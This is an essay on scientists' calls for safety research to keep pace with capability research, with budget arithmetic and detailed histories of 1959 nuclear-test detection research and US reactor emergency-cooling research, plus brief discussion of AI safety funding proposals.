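# Scientists' calls for safety research to keep pace with dangerous technologies

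## What these calls ask for

Scientists have repeatedly and publicly asked that research on the dangers of a technology keep pace with research that makes it more powerful. A panel advising the US government did so in 1959 over the detection of underground nuclear tests. Similar requests followed about nuclear reactors and recombinant DNA (genetic material joined from different organisms). In this century, scientists have made such requests about technologies including nanomaterials (engineered at the scale of billionths of a metre), experiments that make pathogens more dangerous, gene drives (which spread a genetic change through a wild population), mirror life (hypothetical organisms made of mirror-image molecules) and artificial intelligence (AI). The latest proposals on AI date from 2026.

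In these public statements, scientists call for safety research to grow in proportion to capability research. This is easy to agree with, but acting on it requires deciding which work counts as safety research and who will give up resources for it.

### Engines and brakes

Safety research is meant to find, measure, prevent or contain the harms of a technology. Capability research is meant to make a technology more powerful, cheaper or more widely usable. At a car maker, work on the brakes is safety research and work on the engine is capability research, and for most of the car's history even someone with no engineering training could have told them apart.

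Safety spending is harder to separate from other spending in hybrid cars. The US Department of Energy's *Braking Part 1* describes regenerative braking, in which the wheels turn the electric motor to generate electricity for the battery, and the effort of turning it slows the car. An engineer who improves that motor may improve both braking and fuel economy, so which budget should pay for the work is a matter of convention.

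A safety measure may also increase capability. The economist Joseph Schumpeter wrote in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942) that cars go faster than they would without brakes. He was defending patents and other business practices that look restrictive but, in his view, protect expansion. A gain in capability that safety research produces as a side effect is called a spillover, and its size has to be measured. For example, on a closed course, drivers who had heard an explanation of antilock brakes and practised with them drove faster than drivers with conventional brakes. Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues (2002) then lent drivers instrumented cars for two months of normal use, one month with antilock brakes and one without. Their study for the US road safety agency, *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.2*, found that the drivers went no faster with antilock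 brakes on real roads.

Many advances in AI safety also make models more capable. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, give truthfulness as an example. A model can become more truthful by getting more facts right, by matching its confidence better to its accuracy, or by becoming more honest. Getting more facts right is a gain in general capabilities, so they advise safety researchers to work on the other two. They also advise researchers to measure a new method's effect on general capabilities as well as on safety.

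In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) ran a check of this kind on the field's benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers score their models. For each of 26 chat models, they combined results on general tests of knowledge and reasoning into one ability score. They then measured how closely the models' scores on each safety benchmark correlated with ability. The correlation was 79 percent for MT-Bench, a conversation test designed to reflect what human users prefer; they count anything under 40 percent as low. A company could therefore raise its score on such a test by training a bigger model and advertise the result as progress on safety. This would be relabelling, which means counting work as safety research when its main purpose is something else.

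Governments have mostly defined safety research by its purpose. The US nanotechnology programme counted a project if its "primary purpose" was to understand and address the technology's risks. In *Nanotechnology*, testimony for the audit office of the US Congress, Robinson (2008) reported that 22 of the 119 projects the agencies had counted in fiscal year 2006 did not meet that description. Many of the 22 were about using nanotechnology to clean up pollution or detect unrelated hazards, and nobody had told the agencies how to divide the cost of a project with more than one purpose. The official total was $37.7 million, about 3 percent of the nanotechnology research budget. Maynard (2008), a physicist by training who advised a think-tank project on nanotechnology, told Congress that only about $13 million, or 1 percent, had gone to highly relevant risk research. Calls for a percentage of funding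 therefore also need to specify who decides which projects count.

Dual-use research, whose results can be used for good or harm, is also hard to judge by its purpose alone. Someone who makes a virus spread more easily to learn which wild strains to watch is trying to improve safety, but creates something dangerous in the process.

### Shares, milestones and pleas

The most concrete calls are for a minimum share of a research budget, or of computing power, to be reserved for safety research. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues asked companies and public funders to reserve at least a third of their AI research budgets. Maynard asked for a tenth of federal nanotechnology research money, and for at least $50 million a year for research aimed at specific, urgent questions. The dollar minimum would protect that research if the overall budget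 shrank. Both proposals specify spending, which an auditor can check once everyone agrees on the definitions, but a laboratory could spend the full third and learn nothing useful.

Under a milestone condition, developers can't take the next step in capability until researchers have reached a stated safety result, however much the research costs. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, has proposed something similar for AI systems that do AI research. Policymakers would set thresholds for dangerous activities in advance, and if developers crossed one, incentives would push money and staff out of those activities and into safety work or wider use of AI. Milestone conditions are hard to apply because somebody has to judge which safety result is good enough, and a company waiting to take the next step has a stake in that decision.

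Other calls ask for more money without giving an amount or a condition. In 2006 Maynard told Congress that the government needed a plan for nanotechnology risks with "sufficient funding to do the job", a phrase that comes from the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies' *Nanotechnology Development Suffers from Lack of Risk Research Plan*. Taken alone, that phrase would let a funder claim to have met the request at almost any level of spending, but Maynard also named the $50 million in the same testimony.

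A moratorium, by contrast, is an agreed halt to some line of research, for a set time or until a condition is met. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites the 2023 request by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, that AI companies stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Such a halt can end without anyone having learned anything about safety. A moratorium that lasts until a condition is met is close to a milestone condition. The two differ mostly in timing, since a moratorium stops work that people are ready to do now, while a milestone condition lets them continue until they reach a specified point. A ban has no planned end. Ordinary regulation, such as licences, inspections and liability for damage, governs how people do the work. A company can often comply without paying for any new research, although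 the threat of liability may give it a reason to fund some.

Some statements fit none of these descriptions. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier". They wanted the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), but did not ask for a share or a halt.

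Other calls fit several of these categories at once. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974) asked scientists everywhere to join them in putting off two types of experiment until someone had evaluated the hazards better or developed adequate ways to stop the molecules spreading. This was a moratorium that would end when a milestone was met. The second of the two possible milestones was containment, meaning physical or biological barriers that keep a hazardous material or organism from spreading. They also wanted a government committee to oversee experiments on the hazards and write guidelines, and an international meeting early the next year, but they didn't specify a sum or share of funding. Bengio and colleagues combined their demand for a third of the budget with "if-then" commitments, in which a company states beforehand what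 safety measures it will take if its systems show specified dangerous abilities. They also wanted licensing, outside audits, liability, and governments with the power to halt development.

### A budget of 100

Suppose a research programme spends 100 a year, 10 on safety and 90 on capability, and its managers agree to raise the safety share to one third. If the total stays at 100, safety gets 33.3 and capability drops from 90 to 66.7, a cut of about a quarter. If the managers keep capability at 90, safety has to rise to 45, a third of the new total of 135. If they want to spend equally on both and still keep capability at 90, safety has to rise to 90 and the total to 180.

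| | Safety | Capability | Total | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 | 90 | 100 | 10% |
| One third, same total | 33.3 | 66.7 | 100 | 33.3% |
| One third, capability unchanged | 45 | 90 | 135 | 33.3% |
| Equal spending, capability unchanged | 90 | 90 | 180 | 50% |

Spending "one third" on safety may mean more than tripling the safety budget or multiplying it by four and a half. Only the first, cheaper option slows capability research. If all the money goes to either safety or capability research, a third for safety still leaves capability research with twice as much.

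Extra spending on safety research has to come out of other spending. At a frontier lab, a company that develops the most capable AI systems of its time, the scarce resource is compute, the computing power used to train, study and run those systems. Gan points out that such a lab also uses compute to serve paying customers, not just for safety and capability research. The lab can therefore take compute for extra safety work from either capability research or customer service, and only taking it from capability research delays the next model.

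If safety gets a share *f* of the budget and capability gets the rest, *f*/(1 − *f*) units go to safety for each unit that goes to capability. Safety gets a ninth of a unit when its share is 10 percent, half a unit at one third, and a whole unit at one half. The formula shows why a constant share does not guarantee that safety results arrive before people need them.

Suppose the programme that gives safety research 10 percent of its budget starts with 100 and doubles its budget every year. Suppose also that the technology becomes dangerous once capability research has spent 270, and that the safety result people will need by then costs 60. Capability research spends 90 in the first year and 180 in the second, so the technology becomes dangerous at the end of the second year. By then safety research has received only 30, and the result arrives during the third year, even though the safety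 budget grew as fast as the capability budget. With a constant one-third share, safety research would have received 135 by the time capability research had spent 270. That would have been enough for a result costing 60, but not for one costing 200.

If safety research gets a constant share of spending, total safety spending by the moment of danger will be the same fraction of total capability spending, however fast both have grown. Whether that is enough depends on the cost of the safety result needed, which nobody knows in advance.

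This assumes that research progress is proportional to spending, which isn't true of some research. If the result depends on a three-year study of exposed workers, no share of the funding will deliver it in two years. Cutting capability spending helps by delaying the danger point, which adding safety money does not do. The delay in this example is small, however. If safety research gets one third of the original total, the danger point moves from the end of the second year to about a quarter of the way into the third.

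The timing of the effort also matters. In Gan's model of an AI lab, safety knowledge acquired early is worth more because it reduces every later risk, which favours spending heavily on safety at the start. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, considers limits on capability research. It expects that holding such research to a constant percentage of compute would gain time mostly while systems are still fairly weak. The group would rather have the time later, when the risk is higher and AI systems could help with the safety work. A flat percentage is easy to state, but neither Gan nor the group would probably choose it on the merits.

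### Five questions and eight cases

The first thing to establish about any of these calls is who made it. Scientists who ask for money for their field may well be right, but they stand to gain, whereas Berg and colleagues proposed postponing experiments that people in their own field wanted to do. The next is what they asked for, in their own words, because later accounts tend to mention only the moratorium or the percentage.

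The third question is what governments and companies actually spent. Promises and official totals are weak evidence of this, partly because of relabelling and diversion (spending money granted for safety research on something else). The fourth question is what the research found. A finding that the danger was smaller than feared counts as much as a working safeguard.

The last question is whether anything changed, and good results do not settle it. Antilock brakes performed very well on test tracks, yet Mazzae and colleagues began from crash statistics in which the safety benefit for cars was far smaller than experts had expected. Rules or designs that changed after a call might also have changed anyway, and the order of events is poor evidence that the call caused the change.

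The eight cases, from test detection in 1959 to the AI proposals of 2026, are all well documented, which limits what anyone can infer from them. Calls leave good records when they lead to a committee, a budget line, an audit or a long public quarrel. A call that everyone ignored may survive only as a letter in an old journal, or not at all. Even if funding rose after six of the eight, the success rate of all such calls could be far lower, because nobody knows how many others there were. The cases also offer no comparison group, because they include no technologies that turned out safe, or did harm, without a scientist having made such a call. They can show how a request led to funding, where the money went, and sometimes why a result came too late to matter.

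## Detecting nuclear tests: the Berkner panel of 1959

In 1954 fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test reached a Japanese fishing boat, killing one man and making several others seriously ill. Fears about fallout pushed the United States and the Soviet Union to discuss a ban on nuclear testing. In September 1957 the United States exploded a small bomb, code-named Rainier, deep enough under Nevada that no radioactive products escaped. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) traces how underground testing complicated the comprehensive test ban treaty (CTBT) that diplomats began to negotiate in 1958.

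Instruments can detect a bomb exploding in the air from its sound, radio pulse and debris. A deep underground explosion can be detected only from its seismic waves, vibrations that travel through the Earth, and earthquakes produce those too. About ten earthquakes a day send out waves as large as those from the underground Rainier test. *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC* relayed to the National Security Council an early estimate that US stations would almost certainly detect a 10-kiloton underground explosion (equal to 10,000 tons of TNT) but could not identify it as nuclear. A government could therefore test secretly during a ban and claim that the seismic waves came from an earthquake.

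### What the Geneva experts thought detectable

Scientists from four Western and four Eastern bloc countries met in Geneva in July and August 1958 to work out how to police a nuclear test ban. To tell underground tests from earthquakes, this Conference of Experts relied on the direction in which the ground first moves. An explosion pushes rock outwards on all sides, so the P-wave, the first seismic wave to arrive, should lift the ground at every distant station. In an earthquake, blocks of rock slip past each other, so the ground should first drop at some stations, and a clear first movement downwards would rule out an explosion.

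The Western delegation first calculated that identifying one-kiloton explosions would take about 650 monitoring posts worldwide, while the Soviets proposed about 100. They settled on 160 to 170 land posts and about 10 ships, with a less demanding target. In *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, an account for the CIA, Scoville reports that they concluded this network would identify at least 90 percent of seismic events equivalent to five kilotons or more. Inspectors might have to visit the sites of the unidentified events, perhaps as many as 100 a year. The experts had seismic data from only one underground nuclear explosion, Rainier.

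The estimate lasted about four months. In October 1958 the United States ran the Hardtack II test series, and in January its negotiators told the Soviets that the network would reach 90 percent only at about 20 kilotons. The explosions had produced weaker signals than seismologists had expected from the Rainier test. Small earthquakes are far more common than large ones, so with weaker signals, many more earthquakes looked like a bomb of a given size. Background noise also made the first movement of the ground harder to read.

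When Soviet seismologists finally agreed to discuss the new data, in late 1959, they drew a different line through it. Barth, in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, gives both versions, where *M* is seismic magnitude and *Y* is the explosion's yield in kilotons:

- American: *M* = 3.65 + log *Y*
- Soviet: *M* = 4.2 + ⅔ log *Y*

At 20 kilotons the two formulas give similar magnitudes, 4.95 and 5.07. At one kiloton the American formula gives 3.65 and the Soviet formula gives 4.2. The Americans therefore expected 25,000 earthquakes a year worldwide above the one-kiloton level, while the Soviets expected 3,000. Barth found that every scientist at the talks took his own country's side, even though the Americans disagreed among themselves about whether a ban was a good idea.

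Physicists at the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, had meanwhile raised a worse possibility. If a tester set off a bomb in a large enough underground cavity, the walls would spring back instead of being crushed, and the seismic signal might shrink by a factor of up to 300. Lloyd Berkner's panel, which the White House had just set up, studied this in March 1959. *Memorandum From Berkner to Killian* (Berkner, 1959) reported that a reduction "by a factor of ten or more" was possible. The panel's preliminary theory gave a factor of about 700, which would make a 3.5-megaton bomb look like a five-kiloton one. The panel did not trust that figure. Nobody knew how much cracks in the rock would weaken the effect, and the cavity would need roughly 150,000 cubic metres for each kiloton. Digging it in salt would cost about a million dollars per kiloton. The panel wanted experiments, including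 nuclear ones.

### What the panel asked for

James Killian, President Eisenhower's science adviser, had appointed the panel to find ways of improving the Geneva network without adding staffed posts. Its members included the seismologists Frank Press and Carl Romney, the physicist Hans Bethe and the statistician John Tukey. In its first report, the Panel on Seismic Improvement (1959) suggested four improvements:

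- using slow surface waves as well as P-waves, which it thought would clear at least a quarter of the events of five kilotons or more as earthquakes
- placing unstaffed stations 170 km apart in earthquake regions
- installing 100 seismometers at each post instead of 10
- lowering seismometers into holes thousands of feet deep

The panel also found that seismology had received weaker support than many other sciences, and said that vigorous research was "certain to produce many improvements that cannot now be predicted". This was a bold promise from a panel that included several seismologists, and some of the money later went to members' own institutions. Press, in *Scientific Aspects of The Nuclear Test Ban*, described the digital seismograph that his university, Caltech, was building under the programme.

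The State Department's *Memorandum for Killian* (1959) summarises the panel's March recommendations. The panel called for a single research programme, centrally directed and funded, and reviewed by a committee of scientists. One laboratory would develop and try out the monitoring system. A series of test explosions would start immediately, to gather data in different kinds of rock and check theories about how tests could be concealed. According to Richards and Zavales, the panel outlined spending of about $18 million a year on research and better instruments, plus $12 million a year for two years on chemical and nuclear explosions. Before 1960, national support for pure seismology was about $0.7 million a year.

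These sums were for specific work rather than a fixed share of spending, and the panel compared seismology with other sciences, not with weapons research. It wanted the government to develop ways to verify an agreement before one existed. AI company employees made a similar request in 2026, when they asked for tools that could slow AI development if that became necessary.

### Project Vela Uniform

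On 2 September 1959, less than six months after the panel's final report, the Defense Department began a research programme in response, according to the National Academies' *Research Support History*. The department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) ran the seismic part, Project Vela Uniform. Federal support for seismology was about $500,000 in 1958, and annual funding for earthquake research reached almost $30 million by 1961, according to GAO's *Need For A National Earthquake Research Program*. That is close to the panel's $18 million and $12 million combined. Barth writes that funding increased more than 30-fold under the Defense Department.

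According to GAO, the congressional audit office, the growth turned to decline in 1964 as the project met many of its goals. Before 1970 the programme had spent $202 million on seismology, including building and running large arrays. ARPA's budget for seismic research and monitoring arrays then fell from $31 million in 1970 to $8 million by 1979.

Part of this paid for the World-Wide Standardized Seismograph Network. The panel had wanted modern, identical instruments with accurate clocks at 100 to 200 existing stations, and the US government supplied about 115 stations in more than 60 countries and territories. Press called it the "giveaway" programme and compared it to handing 100 cyclotrons to 100 universities. Peterson and Hutt (2014), in *World-Wide Standardized Seismograph Network*, write that its purpose was to produce data for basic research, not to watch for tests. *Vela*, an account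 by ARPA's successor, DARPA, instead describes it as a network for detecting underground nuclear tests. It served both purposes. Six of its stations recorded the first Soviet underground test, in October 1961, and its earthquake records supported the theory of global tectonics, which explains how the Earth's crust moves. It is therefore hard to say how much of the spending was safety research.

Some early results weakened the case for a ban. In December 1961 the United States exploded a three-kiloton device, Gnome, in a salt deposit in New Mexico. The signal was stronger than that of a five-kiloton test in Nevada, which was encouraging. But seismologists calculated that the explosion was about 130 km deep, when it was actually about 350 metres deep. Under the rules the Soviets had proposed, inspectors would have dismissed it as an earthquake.

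Other findings also improved the prospects for detection. Seismologists using newer records cut their estimate of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from 100 a year to about 40. Instruments in deep boreholes improved the signal-to-noise ratio five- or tenfold. Muffling a bomb also proved harder in practice than in theory. Small chemical explosions in cavities confirmed the muffling effect, but the reduction was less than the predicted 300-fold. A project to dig a cavity for a nuclear shot of only 100 tons had spent more than its $3.2 million budget by 1965 without starting on the cavity.

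### Comparing two magnitudes

The method that eventually worked compares two measurements of the same event. The body-wave magnitude, *m*b, comes from the P-wave, which travels through the Earth's interior and has a frequency of roughly 0.5 to 5 cycles a second. The surface-wave magnitude, *M*s, comes from waves that spread over the surface at a frequency of about one cycle every 20 seconds. Underground explosions produce surface waves much less efficiently than shallow earthquakes do, so an explosion will normally have a lower *M*s than an earthquake with the same *m*b.

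An analyst starts by locating the event. If it lies more than 30 km down, or more than 25 km out to sea, the analyst can class it as an earthquake. Richards and Zavales cite a study in which this step classified 90 percent of events with an *m*b of 4.5 or more. For each remaining event, the analyst measures *m*b and *M*s, then compares the *M*s with the usual value for an earthquake with that *m*b. A much lower *M*s suggests an explosion. In the same study, this comparison identified all of the remaining 10 percent.

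One underground test in the Aleutian Islands had an *M*s of 3.9, while an earthquake with the same *m*b would have had an *M*s of about 6.1. Each unit on these scales represents a tenfold difference in wave size, so the gap of 2.2 means the test's surface waves were about 160 times smaller than an earthquake's. The gap is often narrower. In Nevada it averaged 0.8, a factor of just over six, but that was enough to distinguish explosions from earthquakes even below magnitude 4.

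The panel had put surface waves first on its list in January 1959, although it had different comparisons in mind. In June 1963, seismologists published strong evidence for the difference between earthquakes and explosions, and they worked on the measurements for years afterwards. Richards and Zavales conclude that the method came too late to affect the negotiations of 1958 to 1963.

### A partial ban

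In 1961 the United States wanted 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory. After Vela's first results and the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy asked for 8 to 10, and Khrushchev offered 2 or 3. The research probably helped bring the American number down, but neither side would close the remaining gap of a few inspections, and Kennedy doubted that the Senate would accept a comprehensive treaty anyway. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Underground tests remained legal, and the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 of them over the next three decades.

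Critics could say that detection research had served the military all along. The Defense Department paid for it, and American officials wanted to know about Soviet weapons with or without a treaty. The department also planned to attach studies of weapons effects to nuclear explosions meant for seismic research. Officials had expected this objection. *Note From Smith to Gray* (Smith, 1959) enclosed a letter in which a US under secretary proposed meeting it by inviting the Soviets to supply the bombs. The Soviets instead asked to open each device before it went off. Press thought this request legitimate, and in 1961 the US government said it would seek a law to allow it.

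The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted four safeguards in return for accepting the 1963 treaty, and Kennedy agreed to them. One was better monitoring, and another was an extensive programme of underground testing to improve the American arsenal. Safety research and capability research thus grew under the same bargain. Richards and Zavales find that much of the later progress in detection came from monitoring tests that a full ban would have prevented.

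The other charge is that research gave governments a reason to wait. Khrushchev at first rejected technical talks because he saw them as a way to delay a ban. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* records a US official arguing in January 1959, while officials were studying the Hardtack data, that the country would look far better if the talks broke down over controls than over the link to wider disarmament. The remark shows that officials saw a use for the technical dispute, though not that they invented it. The Soviets were willing to join a research programme but refused to allow experiments on muffled explosions, because they considered it immoral to look for better ways of hiding tests.

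Press replied that any treaty would remain under "a cloud of uncertainty" until someone established how well muffling worked. That is a fair defence for the period up to 1963, because the first-motion method was failing, its replacement had only just been published, and a government that signed a full ban would have had to rely partly on trust that others were complying.

The defence is much weaker for the late 1960s, when, Richards and Zavales find, monitoring reached the standard the United States had wanted in 1963. Romney had told Congress in 1959 that Soviet and Chinese territory would produce 100 to 500 earthquakes a year that could not be distinguished from five-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s the number had turned out to be about zero. Yet in 1973 a U.S. Senate resolution was still urging the president to negotiate a comprehensive ban, and a 1974 treaty limited underground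 tests to 150 kilotons, ten times the size of the Hiroshima bomb. The negotiators of 1963 had made adequate detection a condition for a comprehensive ban, but they had never agreed on what counted as adequate, and nothing obliged any country to sign once detection was good enough.

Countries adopted the text of a comprehensive test ban treaty at the United Nations in September 1996. Its monitoring system has 170 seismic stations, about as many as the Geneva experts had recommended in 1958, and the 50 main ones can detect events down to about magnitude 3.25 in Eurasia and North America. The treaty has not entered into force, because all 44 countries listed in its text must ratify it first. The US Senate voted against ratification in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

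## Reactor safety research in the United States

The Berkner panel outlined its seismic programme in 1959, and by 1961 the US government was funding a similar one. Scientists who advised the government on nuclear power stations waited much longer for the research they requested. In 1966 they asked for research into whether a reactor's emergency cooling would work in a serious accident, but nobody tested the cooling on a running reactor until December 1978.

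These scientists sat on the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which advised on applications to build reactors but could not grant or refuse a licence. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) held that power, which Congress had given it in 1954 along with responsibility for promoting nuclear power. By 1966 electricity companies were ordering many reactors, and larger ones than before. Walker's *Containing the Atom* (1992) finds that the AEC feared slow licensing would disrupt the boom in orders. Walker worked as a historian for the agency that inherited the AEC's regulatory duties, but his account is critical of the AEC.

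### How a reactor loses its cooling

A large American reactor of the early 1970s held about 100 tons of uranium, in ceramic pellets inside tens of thousands of fuel rods. Each rod's outer tube, called the cladding, was made of a zirconium alloy. The splitting of uranium nuclei heated the centres of the pellets to about 2,200°C. Water under high pressure flowed between the rods, kept the cladding at about 315°C and carried off the heat that drove the turbines.

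In a loss-of-coolant accident, this water escapes. *Compendium of ECCS research for realistic LOCA analysis*, a US government report, applies the term to everything from a small leak to a complete break of the largest pipe. Reactor engineers of the 1960s concentrated on the complete break because they regarded it as the worst case.

When the pipe breaks, the pressure collapses and the water rushes out, much of it as steam, in what engineers call the blowdown. The chain reaction stops by itself because there is too little water left to slow down the neutrons. But the fragments of split uranium are still radioactive, and their decay gives off enough heat to melt the core. The emergency core cooling system has a minute or so to get water back to the rods, by spraying the core or flooding it.

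In that minute, the hot zirconium cladding can react with steam, producing more heat and hydrogen that can burn or explode. The reaction also makes the cladding brittle. If the rods shatter, the core may collapse into a heap that water cannot flow through. Even if they only swell, they can block the channels between them.

If the emergency cooling fails altogether, the core starts to melt within minutes. According to *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety*, a 1970s account that sides with the AEC's critics, experts expected the molten core to get through the steel reactor vessel within an hour and through the concrete floor of the containment building within about a day. They thought explosions might crack the building earlier and release radioactive gas into the air.

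The AEC had long treated the containment building as the last independent barrier. By the autumn of 1966, its experts accepted that the building might not hold if the core of a large reactor melted. Public safety therefore depended heavily on emergency cooling, with which the experts had very little experience.

### A letter the committee did not send

In 1966 the advisory committee reviewed plans for two large reactors, Dresden III in Illinois and Indian Point II in New York. It drafted a letter to the AEC about core melting, and some members approved the plants on the understanding that the letter would go out. At a meeting on 8 September, the AEC's commissioners and staff worried that the public would misunderstand it. Glenn Seaborg, the chairman, feared that it would hurt the industry and proposed that a task force study the problem first. The committee gave way and in October sent Seaborg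 a list of research priorities instead. At the top were ways to cope with a melted core and the performance of emergency cooling.

That same month, part of the fuel melted in the Enrico Fermi reactor in Michigan. Investigators took many months to discover that two loose pieces of zirconium had blocked the coolant. The builders had installed the zirconium as a safety measure, to separate and disperse molten fuel in an accident. The Fermi plant used liquid sodium instead of water as its coolant, so the AEC learned little from the accident about the reactors on order.

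Half of the task force's 12 members came from industry, and its chairman, William Ergen, privately warned the advisory committee that its report might be too optimistic. The report, released in October 1967, was the first official public statement that a containment building could fail after a loss of coolant, though the task force also expressed confidence in existing emergency cooling. The AEC announced the report in a press release that did not indicate its contents, and withdrew the report's serial number, which made copies harder to find.

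The advisory committee was disappointed, and in February 1968 it again asked for a "vigorous" research programme on large core meltdowns and emergency cooling. It also wanted designers to look for reactors that could withstand a meltdown even if the emergency cooling failed. In 1967 its executive secretary, Raymond Fraley, had written of the safety margin: "Hopefully there is considerable margin but this has yet to be proven."

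The committee hoped to have better evidence before the owners of plants under construction applied for operating licences. This resembles a milestone condition, except that the AEC could issue the licences even if the research was late.

Reactor manufacturers thought much of this research unnecessary. Theodore Rockwell, who led an industry group that reviewed the AEC's programme in 1967, complained that it concentrated on very unlikely accidents. He wanted more work on preventing "realistic" accidents and said that pipes do not suddenly break clean through. The manufacturers had a commercial interest in opposing the research, since every new safety question could delay a sale, but Rockwell's complaint about priorities deserved more attention than it got.

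### LOFT and the missing money

The AEC's main response to the committee was the Loss-of-Fluid Test, or LOFT, a small reactor in Idaho in which researchers would cause an accident on purpose. The plan dates to 1962, according to a history of the reactor by the OECD LOFT Project (1990), a later international programme. The AEC first intended to run a single test, in which the core would lose its coolant and melt while instruments recorded whether the containment held. In 1967 it decided to study emergency cooling instead. At that time the contractor, Phillips Petroleum, expected to run the nuclear tests between May 1971 and September 1972. By early 1970 the AEC did not expect them to start until late 1974.

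The change of purpose was sensible, but the redesign nearly halted construction for two years. Milton Shaw, who ran the AEC's Division of Reactor Development and Technology, blamed Phillips for poor management, and another company took over most of the work. Shaw caused some of the delay himself by insisting that LOFT meet strict quality standards. Phillips objected that this made little sense for a reactor meant to have an accident. Shaw replied that a substandard part could break during a test and ruin the results.

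The Vietnam War and new social programmes were also straining the federal budget, and the Bureau of the Budget asked why the cost of safety research should keep rising when the AEC was licensing reactors it had judged to be safe. The AEC answered that a construction permit was not an operating licence and that many safety questions remained open. The Bureau kept the existing safety budget but refused most of the requested increase.

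Shaw's priority was the fast breeder reactor, which produces more fuel than it uses. The AEC's commissioners and their overseers in Congress wanted it too. As breeder safety research took a growing part of the budget, spending on the safety of ordinary water-cooled reactors fell from more than $30 million a year in the mid-1960s to about $23 million a year between 1968 and 1971.

Robert Gillette, a reporter for *Science*, found that $12 million, or 8.5 percent of what Congress had appropriated for reactor safety research from 1965 to 1968, had been spent on other things or not spent at all. According to *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety*, Gillette also reported that Shaw's office had spent money meant for the safety of conventional reactors on developing the breeder. Diverting money in this way was a plainer offence than the relabelling that auditors later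 found in the nanotechnology budget.

The $12 million combines diverted and unspent money, so the amount diverted in those years was probably smaller. Ordinary budget decisions, which required no misuse of appropriations, reduced the research's funding by more, at least $7 million a year from 1968 to 1971, or at least $28 million in total. A fixed share for reactor safety research might not have prevented this, because work on the breeder's safety would have counted towards that share.

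### Tests on a nine-inch core

While LOFT was under construction, researchers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on small models. In November and December 1970 they ran four tests with a core nine inches (23 cm) long, compared with 144 inches in a power station. They heated the core with electricity, let the cooling water escape through a break and then injected emergency water. Steam pressure kept the emergency water away from the core, and about 90 percent of it flowed out through the break. In a preliminary analysis, the researchers found "little or no cooling by the emergency coolant".

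The system might still have worked in a power station. The model had a single cooling loop, while commercial reactors had two to four, so emergency water in a real reactor would have more ways to reach the core. It was more worrying that the computer programs engineers used to predict how emergency cooling would perform had not predicted what happened in the model. The AEC relied on such programs to judge real reactors.

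Harold Price, the AEC's director of regulation, put Stephen Hanauer, a former chairman of the advisory committee, in charge of a review. Hanauer soon learned that the Idaho team had dismantled the test model to build a better one and had no money to put it back together. Eight of the twelve researchers supporting LOFT were about to lose their jobs.

Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee heated fuel rods until the rods failed. Industry tests had indicated that the cladding would swell by no more than 60 percent, but the Oak Ridge team found that swelling might exceed 100 percent. Manufacturers also maintained that the cladding would survive if it stayed below about 1,480°C, but at Oak Ridge it became significantly brittle after two minutes at 1,370°C, or after 35 minutes at 1,065°C.

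In June 1971 the AEC cancelled the funding for these experiments. William Cottrell, who directed nuclear safety research at Oak Ridge, wrote, "We are astounded at your decision to discontinue this experimental work." He added that nobody really knew what would happen in a core that lost its coolant. The AEC was short of money and was cutting research in Idaho too, so the cancellation may not have been an attempt to suppress the findings, but it stopped work on one of the main uncertainties in the rules that the AEC issued that month.

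### The interim rules and the Union of Concerned Scientists

The AEC tried to keep the Idaho and Oak Ridge results to itself, and at first did not tell even the congressional committee that oversaw it. After the *Washington Post* reported the Idaho tests in May 1971, Seaborg asked the White House budget office for emergency research money and got $2 million. An AEC manager told Congress that the agency needed another $30 or $40 million.

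On 19 June the AEC announced interim criteria for emergency cooling, without waiting for Hanauer's final report. Owners had to show by calculation that after a loss of coolant the cladding would stay below 2,300°F (1,260°C) and cool down before it became brittle, and that no more than 1 percent of it would react with water or steam. Because of the Idaho tests, designers also had to assume that any emergency water injected during the blowdown would miss the core. The AEC expected a few reactors to reduce their power, by 7 or 8 percent at two units in Florida and by about 2 percent at Indian Point II.

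The criteria soon met organised opposition. The Union of Concerned Scientists had started at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1969 to protest against the misuse of technology in the Vietnam War and the arms race. In the spring of 1971 Daniel Ford, an economist in his twenties, noticed that the public had 30 days to request a hearing on the new Pilgrim reactor near Boston, and he persuaded the Union to intervene. Its chief technical expert, the MIT physicist Henry Kendall, later admitted that he hadn't even been sure at first how the two main types of water-cooled reactor differed.

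In July the Union published a report saying that emergency cooling was "likely to fail" in an accident. The Union wanted a moratorium on new operating licences until the problem was resolved. Two national television networks covered the report that evening.

Ford, Kendall and a colleague visited Oak Ridge in November and were surprised to find that the scientists there largely agreed with them. Kendall had used the laboratory's data to estimate that about 85 percent of the fuel rods could swell enough to block 70 to 100 percent of a cooling channel. Oak Ridge's associate director told Shaw that Kendall was using the data properly, within the limits of their accuracy. In December the licensing board for Indian Point II announced that it did not have enough information to grant a licence. The AEC called a national hearing to avoid having the same argument over every reactor.

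### The 1972 hearings

The hearings opened in January 1972 and took 135 days over a year and a half. *Seventies*, an online history of reactor safety, puts the transcript at more than 22,000 pages. The AEC refused to let the intervenors summon witnesses or documents. It released many internal memos under threat of a lawsuit, and the intervenors received others in unmarked envelopes.

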